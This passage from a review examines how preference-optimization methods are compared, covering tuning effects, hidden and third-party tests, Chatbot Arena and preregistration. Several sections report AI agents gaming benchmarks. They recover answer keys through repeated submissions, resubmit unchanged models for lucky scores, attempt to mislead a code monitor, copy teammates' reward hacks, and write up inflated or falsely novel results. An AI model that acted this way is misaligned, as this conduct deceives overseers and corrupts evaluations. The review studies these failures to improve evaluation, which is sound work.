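| KTO | 52% | 56% |
| EXO, another direct preference method | 48% | 43% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm | 66% | 64% |

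IPO's lead of four points on summaries is smaller than one standard error, since each win rate comes from only 200 prompts. In dialogue, IPO trails by 19 points, almost four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. Spangher and colleagues still list IPO among the consistently best algorithms. That description fits the summary results, but in dialogue the IPO model did no better than the SFT model.

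The judge's errors probably made the methods look more alike than they are. Spangher and colleagues estimated that it was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a method with a true win rate of 80% would appear to win 62% of the time (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), and a true gap of ten points between two methods would shrink to four.

The results also don't transfer directly to the usual version of DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences during training. They did not test SimPO or ORPO. Many methods did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so even lower rates might have improved their scores and changed the ranking.

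### How much DPO's own settings matter

All these comparisons depend on a well-tuned DPO baseline, and tuning changes DPO's results by more than the gains claimed for most variants. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO alone, varying only the learning rate and β. They measured chat quality in Elo points, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

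On the four-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings left the model below the SFT model. None of these settings was extreme, since the highest learning rate and the highest β in the main grid were each eight times the lowest.

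For a rough comparison, SimPO's original gain on the chat version of Llama, from 40.3% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, corresponds to about 31 Elo points. The models and tests differ, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful, but moderately bad settings for DPO could easily give a rival method a gain of that size.

Copying good settings from another project is also risky. Mahadik and colleagues tested nine combinations of settings on two preference datasets. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination with the best average over 11 benchmarks on one dataset had the worst average on the other. Settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes either. On chat tests, the combinations ranked similarly across the two smallest models and across the three largest, but the rankings in the two groups were negatively correlated. A ranking of methods that reverses as models grow,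 like Li's, could therefore arise because one fixed set of settings suits different methods at different sizes.

The best settings also depended on the goal. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for benchmarks with fixed answers was five times the best one for chat. A developer who tunes a new method for AlpacaEval 2 but takes DPO's settings from a project that tuned it for general knowledge would unknowingly make an unfair comparison.

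The choice of judge made less difference. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers. The two judges' rankings of the nine combinations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for every model above 0.6 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the smallest model, perhaps because its answers were too similar to rank. The agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's peculiarities produced the differences between settings, although the judges could share a bias.

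Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the 295 points may be due to chance. They also didn't test any other loss, so their results can't show whether SimPO or ORPO would be easier to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across settings, though their best scores were no higher. For a team that can do only a few training runs, that stability could matter more than an extra point on AlpacaEval 2.

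The choice of training data can also matter more than the choice of loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model with DPO on five public preference datasets, using the same settings for each. The SFT model averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks. The least useful dataset raised this to 50.2 and the most useful to 54.0. Given what Mahadik and colleagues found, part of this difference may reflect how well the fixed settings suited each dataset.

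### Where the re-tests agree and conflict

The next table shows how far each variant scored above or below DPO. The rows use different tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and test | IPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
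| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | +0.1 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 14B, mathematics | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Li, Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | +2.6 | −11.5 | +4.1 |
| Li, Qwen 7B, GSM8K in the prescribed format | −2.5 | +2.0 | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, summaries | +4 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, dialogue | −19 | – | – |

None of the three variants beats DPO in every row where it appears. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results stay within 2.5 points of DPO, while SimPO's result in Li's study, which used fixed settings, is far outside that range. One would expect this if much of the apparent difference between methods came from their settings. IPO's large deficit in dialogue is an exception, because Spangher and colleagues did tune it. Their online training or the range of settings they searched may have suited IPO badly, or IPO may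 really be worse for that task.

The studies' results also differ on pairwise losses. Two of Li's variants, Cal-DPO and APO, share their names with pointwise methods in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above DPO and APO 1.7 points below, so neither result suggests that pointwise methods have a clear disadvantage. But Li tuned neither method, and Gorbatovski and colleagues would expect little difference in a model this small. One team's experiments on several models therefore support the advantage of pairwise losses well, but Li's study is too different to confirm or refute it.

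The developers of the variants could fairly object to parts of these re-tests. SimPO was tried at only one learning rate in the fairest chat comparison and with an unsuitable β in Li's. ORPO was trained without the single-stage setup that made it attractive. These objections weaken the case that the variants are no better than DPO, but they don't show that the original gains were real. Showing that would require tuning a variant and DPO equally and finding a lead that recurs on new models and tests.

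The claim that the variants and DPO are equally good also needs evidence. A statistically insignificant result can mean that two methods are nearly identical or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. The confidence interval helps distinguish these cases. If it ran from −0.5 to 0.5 points, a user could treat the methods as interchangeable. The interval for SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is roughly −1.4 to 3 points, so a modest advantage for SimPO remains possible.

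Narrower intervals and fairer tuning require a lot of compute. Li's whole study, with about 240 training runs, took around 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours (651 GPU-days) to tune their methods. Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 GPU-hours on DPO alone, although they found that scores after about 30% of a training run already helped predict which settings would do well. Tuning 20 variants as carefully as Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight, with five seeds for every combination of settings, would cost far more than most academic groups can spend.

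## Do hidden and third-party tests solve the problem?

Hidden tests solve one part of the problem well, because developers can't tune a method to items they never see. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings on AlpacaEval 2, and a separate test kept for the end would have removed the luck in that choice. But hiding the items doesn't help if the test measures the wrong quality, the developers publish only their good results, or nobody has tuned the baseline. Secrecy can also weaken if developers submit repeatedly, since every score reveals a little about the answers.

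### AI agents that never saw the final test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied AI agents that optimize benchmark scores far more persistently than most people would. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each of ten alignment failures, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It posted the result on a forum shared by all five agents, then started again. The winning method for a failure was typically the best of roughly 150 tried.

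The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

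The agents knew the names of these visible benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but saw none of the items. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark for each failure. They didn't tell the agents its name, and they stored its data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

| Failure | Gap closed on the visible benchmarks | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
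|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text-based games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks that involve software tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak and a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
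| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different regulation, from a benchmark the agents also optimized |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents also optimized |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, with repeated pressure from the user |

On all ten held-out benchmarks, the method with the best visible score beat the untrained model. If the methods had no real effect and each was equally likely to raise or lower the held-out score, this would happen about once in 1,000 experiments. So the agents had done more than fit the visible benchmarks. It is less clear how much the gains shrank on the held-out benchmarks, because the main results show the held-out gains as bars on a chart without stating how much of the gap each method closed.

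Having several visible benchmarks seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one, the resulting method did not generalize.

### What the held-out benchmarks left open

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, this was lying under pressure, so they excluded tests in which someone instructs the model to lie. This is a sensible way to check whether a fix works in new situations, but the result doesn't support a claim about deception in general, because a model could pass and still lie whenever a user asks it to.

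The held-out benchmarks also couldn't reveal damage to other abilities, so Chen and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, the test of precise instructions. They rejected any method that made a model significantly worse on one of them. IFEval scores still fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used only 200 IFEval prompts, too few to catch a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability stayed the same. Since all ten scores fell, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

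Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmarks to select methods, which made the benchmarks less independent. For each failure, they chose the leading method with the best held-out score to try on a larger model and in Petri, an audit in which another AI model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model for up to five turns. They recognized that a high held-out score could then partly reflect luck, so they treated Petri as the final test for these methods. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

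In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made over 50 attempts to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri as the target. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Petri was a visible test in this experiment, so the 65% is less trustworthy than the Petri results in the main experiment.

Hidden items also don't equalize tuning budgets. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best method won on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison and that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores favours the agents.

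### How repeated scoring gives away the answers

An earlier Anthropic study shows what can happen when agents are allowed to query the final test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the agents recovered, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days.

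The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score each time. In one case, an agent trained a model with many different seeds, kept the best-scoring version, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

Agents also worked out individual labels from the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An agent submits its answers, changes one of them and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which of the two answers is correct. With 1,001 submissions, the agent could recover the whole answer key without opening the file that contains it. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such behaviour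 only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Other shortcuts came from the data. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On programming problems, where the task was to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks.

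Some ideas that exploited such patterns also scored well on the study's out-of-distribution tests, which used problems from other sources or difficulty levels. The unseen problems evidently had the same patterns. A hidden test can therefore miss a shortcut if its creators build it much like the visible one.

As a better check, Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tested them on mathematics and programming. The best method scored 0.97 on chat, 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. These are drops of 3% and 52% from the chat score, although some of the larger drop may be due to the programming task itself. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on programming.

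When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its score on chat as 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method that scored 0.97 would fail at that scale.

The later study by Chen and colleagues closed some of these loopholes. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a monitoring model checked their code before each run. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission of a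 method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure.

### A human discovery as the hidden answer

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, hid a method instead of a set of questions. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique. It compared the results with SDPO, a technique human researchers had recently published that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

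On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented techniques as new when the models' reasoning showed that the techniques came from existing work. Owen and Bye could correct the results because they had the full record of what the models did, but someone with only the write-ups would have had little reason to doubt the results.

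The experiment also became outdated before Owen and Bye finished writing it up. The SDPO paper was probably in newer models' training data, and the best of these models, GPT-6 Astra, got its score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. The experiment covered only one human discovery, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large companies could gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena, even though it seems well protected against tuning because outsiders run it and visitors keep writing new questions. The paper draws on two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Companies could test unreleased models under disguised names, and the Arena published scores only for the versions they released. Meta tested 27 disguised models shortly before releasing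 Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images, and Google tested ten.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the scores of the identical models were within each other's margins of error. Each margin was about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. The objection is correct, but a company that is allowed to keep the higher of two scores still benefits from such chance differences.

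The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. These can't both be right for the same simulation, since more attempts should not bring a smaller gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a lead that means winning only 51.6% of comparisons.

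LMArena also argues that the advantage fades after release, as visitors keep voting on the published model. New votes do help correct for a lucky early score, and fixed benchmarks have no equivalent. But they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits the Arena's visitors. LMArena considers letting companies test several versions a service, because it helps them find their best models. That argument is reasonable if "best" means most popular with those visitors, but weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of accuracy or safety.

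New votes also don't reveal the scores of versions a company discarded. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticized the Arena's first response for not addressing this. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes one score, outsiders can't tell whether the other 26 were nearly as good or much worse.

Frequent testing may also give a company useful training data, because it can keep the visitors' questions that the Arena sends to its servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters. It does suggest that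 a developer can prepare for new questions by learning what such questions are usually like.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. LMArena says any company may test unreleased models, and it says it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups.

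"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the published score will count as provisional until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This would correct for luck in picking the highest-scoring version but leave the discarded scores private.

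### Who tests AI models from outside

Several organizations outside the AI companies test models for more than popularity. METR, a nonprofit that accepts donations, measures how well AI agents carry out long and difficult tasks. The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body that also funds outside research, including Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Much of this work concerns what models can do rather than whether a training method has made them more honest.

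Evaluators' access limits what they can find out. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested models that were already public. With public access, an evaluator can give a model tasks and study its answers, but can't compare it with the same model before safety training. The evaluator may therefore find that the model behaves well but not know which training method was responsible. Only the company that developed the model can provide the earlier version, and it can attach conditions, including limits on what the evaluator may publish.

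Evaluators who use only public models don't need such permission. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. An organization's internal work makes a useful hidden test because developers are unlikely to have trained on it and someone cares whether the result is good.

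Most preference optimization research avoids the access problem because it uses open models. Anyone can download the starting model and, if the researchers release it, the trained one. Qu and colleagues, for instance, could re-score the SimPO models with a new judge without asking a company for help. Outsiders here mainly lack the time and computing power to repeat the training.

### What secrecy costs

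Readers can't check hidden items for mistakes, so they have to trust the people who wrote the test. Suppose a secret test has 500 questions and its answer key is wrong on 4% of them. Those 20 errors are twice the ten-question gap between two methods whose scores differ by two percentage points. If the test were public, somebody would probably notice the wrong answers and report them.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue that private benchmarks give their owners too much authority, because they alone decide who may take the test, how to score it and when to change it. Outsiders can also bias a test without meaning to favour anyone. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all possible tasks. If the test contains only tasks that A can solve and B cannot, A will score 100% and B will score 0%. Wohnig and colleagues see a version of this problem in Humanity's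 Last Exam, whose organizers kept only difficult questions that five chosen models got wrong, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which the questions and answers stay secret until the test and become public afterwards. Before each round, the organizers would publish a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the questions and answers are public, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the organizers did not change them after seeing the results. Each round would replace a fixed share of the questions, and published questions would not count toward new scores.

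This would let outsiders find errors, though only after the scores have appeared. It would also require a steady supply of new questions and people to write and review them. If the new questions are harder than the old ones, a method tested in March can't be compared directly with one tested in June unless both are tested on the same version. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, PeerBench, so they are also promoting their own platform.

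Small groups may have less access to a third-party test even when the same rules apply to everyone. On the Arena, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. At those rates, the Reka model would collect about a tenth as many votes in a day, which would make its margin of error roughly three times as wide. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the least precise scores to developers who may have no other independent test.

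### Which safeguard handles which distortion

| Distortion | Hidden items | A limit on submissions, with every score published | Outsiders design and run the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to particular items | Prevent it until the items leak | Slows the leak | Helps only if the items are also hidden |
| Keeping the luckiest of many scores | Help if developers choose their method first | Lets readers see how many attempts there were | Helps if the outsiders record every attempt |
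| Leaving out bad results | No effect | Prevents it on this test | Helps if the outsiders decide what to publish |
| Writing items that suit one's own method | No effect if the developers write them | No effect | Prevents it |
| Measuring the wrong quality | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the outsiders design a better test |
| Comparing with a weak baseline | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the outsiders also tune the baseline |

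For preference optimization, the last row matters most. A DPO model trained with a poor β would also lose to a well-tuned rival on hidden prompts. Outsiders would have to retrain the DPO model themselves to discover that the gap comes from β and not from the new loss function.

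## Would preregistration work in machine learning?

Preregistration means recording an experiment's hypotheses, tests and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before running it. Hidden test items stop developers from tuning to particular questions, but developers can still decide which results to emphasize once they have the scores. A registered plan lets readers see whether they did. In machine learning, preregistration would probably work well for comparing finished methods, but less well while researchers are still developing a method by trying things out.

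### Three ways to register a plan

The simplest form of preregistration is a time-stamped document. Researchers enter details such as their hypotheses, outcome measures and statistical tests on a website like OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the document private until they are ready to release it, and they can depart from the plan if they report the change. Nobody has to approve the plan or publish the results.

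A registered report adds peer review before there are results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the two stages. Researchers first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal's editors promise to publish the paper whatever the experiment shows. After the experiment, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the evidence.

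A third form of preregistration covers only the final test. Researchers develop their method freely, then register the finished model, its settings and the planned comparison just before running the test once. If the test items are new to them, luck in earlier attempts can't raise the reported score.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Medicine offers a before-and-after comparison. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain clinical trials, and a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones. The last row below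 is a rough count based on Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |

Before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and present the most favourable one as their main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related outcome other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result, they could have reported a benefit in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, or 48 to 56%, close to the share before 2000.

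This supports the idea that registration made the difference but can't prove it. Registration and the date of publication coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials.

The outcomes changed too. About half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than the number of deaths. Only four of the later trials did. This change can't fully explain why fewer trials found benefits, because benefits also became much rarer among trials that counted deaths or events. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

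### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of studies should find support. If half the hypotheses were true and false ones passed 5% of the time, the expected share would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 5, or 42.5%. Unless psychologists are nearly always right and their studies are extremely sensitive, somebody must be filtering the results.

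However, the 52-point gap doesn't measure the effect of registration alone. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers may test riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish the answer either way. People who choose registered reports may also be more careful to begin with. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses. Matching makes the papers more comparable, but their authors may still differ in how careful they are. To isolate the effect, somebody would have to assign similar studies to the two formats at random.

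Time-stamping a plan may achieve less than having it reviewed in advance with a promise of publication. In one comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, just under 70% of the results were positive in each group, though the preregistered studies had larger samples. Perhaps the promise of publication matters more than the plan, because it removes the main reason to hide a negative result.

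### A two-phase plan for predictive models

Machine learning already has a partial substitute for preregistration, which is to set aside test data and use it only once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this leaves researchers too much freedom. In earlier work on social media sharing, a model predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten shares, mainly because few posts do. But when predicting the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

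Their protocol has two phases. Before training, researchers write down the question, the outcome they want to predict, the metric, the baselines and how they will obtain the test data. They then train and tune as they like. In the second phase, before opening the test data, they record the final model, its settings and seed, any earlier contact with the test data, and any changes to the first plan. A team could also use the second phase alone, filing a plan for the final test after months of work on a DPO variant.

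Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol in a 90-minute session with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students were vague about their plans until the researchers reminded them to commit. One student decided during training that another way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the method they had registered.

Five of the six saw benefits in the protocol. But when the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data, which would defeat the protocol's purpose. The sessions tested whether people could use the forms. Without a comparison group, they can't show whether the protocol makes reported scores more accurate.

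### The workshops at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers have also tried registered reports. In *The pre-registration experiment*, the organizers of a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, criticized the pressure to beat the best existing score. They argued that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures. For a second workshop in 2021, the organizers wrote on the NeurIPS website that reviewers should assess the arguments and experimental design "rather than comparing numeric results".

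Two years later, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) that such workshops did not yet seem to have led to publications or a change in practice. They were wrong about the publications, because the first workshop produced a volume of proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, and the second volume appeared in 2022 with a preface by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues.

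The two volumes show that machine learning researchers can complete this kind of review. They don't show that it made the results more reliable, because that would require comparing these papers with similar ones reviewed in the usual way. Workshop papers also tend to count for less in a career than main conference papers, so a promise to publish one is a weaker incentive than the same promise from a psychology journal.

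### Trial and error, speed and secret pilots

Søgaard and colleagues present most of their arguments as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic of preregistration in language research. The sceptic points out that many useful findings come from exploring. One study found that multilingual BERT, a language model, could transfer what it learned in one language to others, even those in a different script, and that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed all these findings in advance.

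The supporter replies that such work is exploratory and needs no registration. For tuning, Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers register the range of settings or the search procedure, without predicting which setting will work best. These answers deal with most of the problem, but the sceptic also worries that registration will become a badge of quality and that supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable questions. Chambers and Tzavella cite some evidence against this fear, an experiment in which 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and about equally novel and creative.

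The objection that preregistration slows research down applies more strongly to registered reports than to time-stamped plans. Language researchers can often run an experiment quickly, so waiting for reviewers to approve it could delay them by months. The supporter answers that experiments with large models are becoming expensive and that early criticism could prevent waste. A time-stamped plan avoids the wait, and Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save it in their code repository.

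Søgaard and colleagues also argue that mistakes in language research do limited harm because others can correct them quickly. This depends on how hard the results are to check. Few groups have the resources to repeat Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuning of DPO and its alternatives each time a new method appears.

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can run a secret pilot and then register a "prediction" they already know to be true. Suppose a team privately tries 20 useless variants of a method on a public benchmark and registers the luckiest. If the registered test uses the same prompts and the same trained model, the team will get largely the same lucky score, and registration will make it look more trustworthy. If the test uses prompts written after the plan was registered, a useless variant has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. So readers need to know when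 the researchers first had access to the test items, as well as when they wrote the plan.

Fresh prompts would still leave the other 19 attempts hidden. A student in Hofman and colleagues' study suggested automatically logging what researchers do during data preparation and training. Such a log could reveal the failed attempts, unless the team ran them elsewhere.

Publishing plans early could let a team register an idea just to claim it, or let a richer group see the plan and finish the work first. Private registration prevents this, but it would let a team file several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that matched its results. A registry could prevent that by releasing every plan after a fixed period.

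Søgaard and colleagues conclude that conferences should require preregistration only for research in which a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal systems. By that standard, the case for preregistration is much stronger for an alignment paper claiming that training has stopped a model from deceiving people than for one reporting slightly better chat answers. A false claim about deception could lead a company to release a dangerous system, while a false claim about chat answers would mainly waste time and computing power.

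Even if researchers follow a preregistered plan exactly, their comparison can still be bad. The plan may give the baseline too little tuning or, as Hofman and colleagues warn, use a metric that is a poor proxy for success in real use.

### Seventeen preregistered experiments on cheating agents

A recent example from alignment research is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The study gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report tasks they couldn't complete. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat that had passed as acceptable work, 94% of agents cheated, compared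 with 4% when it showed only honest work.

Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's repository. It fixed the design, number of agents, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave the range Vaid expected for each result.

The series also shows how registration can accommodate trial and error. Each experiment had a fixed plan, but Vaid could choose the next question after seeing the previous results. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. In a third experiment, Vaid traced the difference to a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

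Vaid discloses some decisions made after the experiments began. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions the cheat detector flagged were real cheats, so Vaid revised the detector, and its precision rose to at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. Vaid planned the pooled analysis only after running the experiments, and therefore treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory results. The paper also reports null results. Agents cheated about as often after a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as without one (54 of 84).

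Outsiders can't yet check all of this. The protocols contain dated amendments with reasons, but Vaid plans to release them only with the published article. In the main text, Vaid doesn't list deviations or name a public registry. The owner of a private repository can usually rewrite its history, including the dates, so a time stamp there is weaker evidence than one from an independent website. Vaid could have kept the protocols secret and still proved their age by publishing a hash of each one beforehand, as Wohnig and colleagues propose for test questions.

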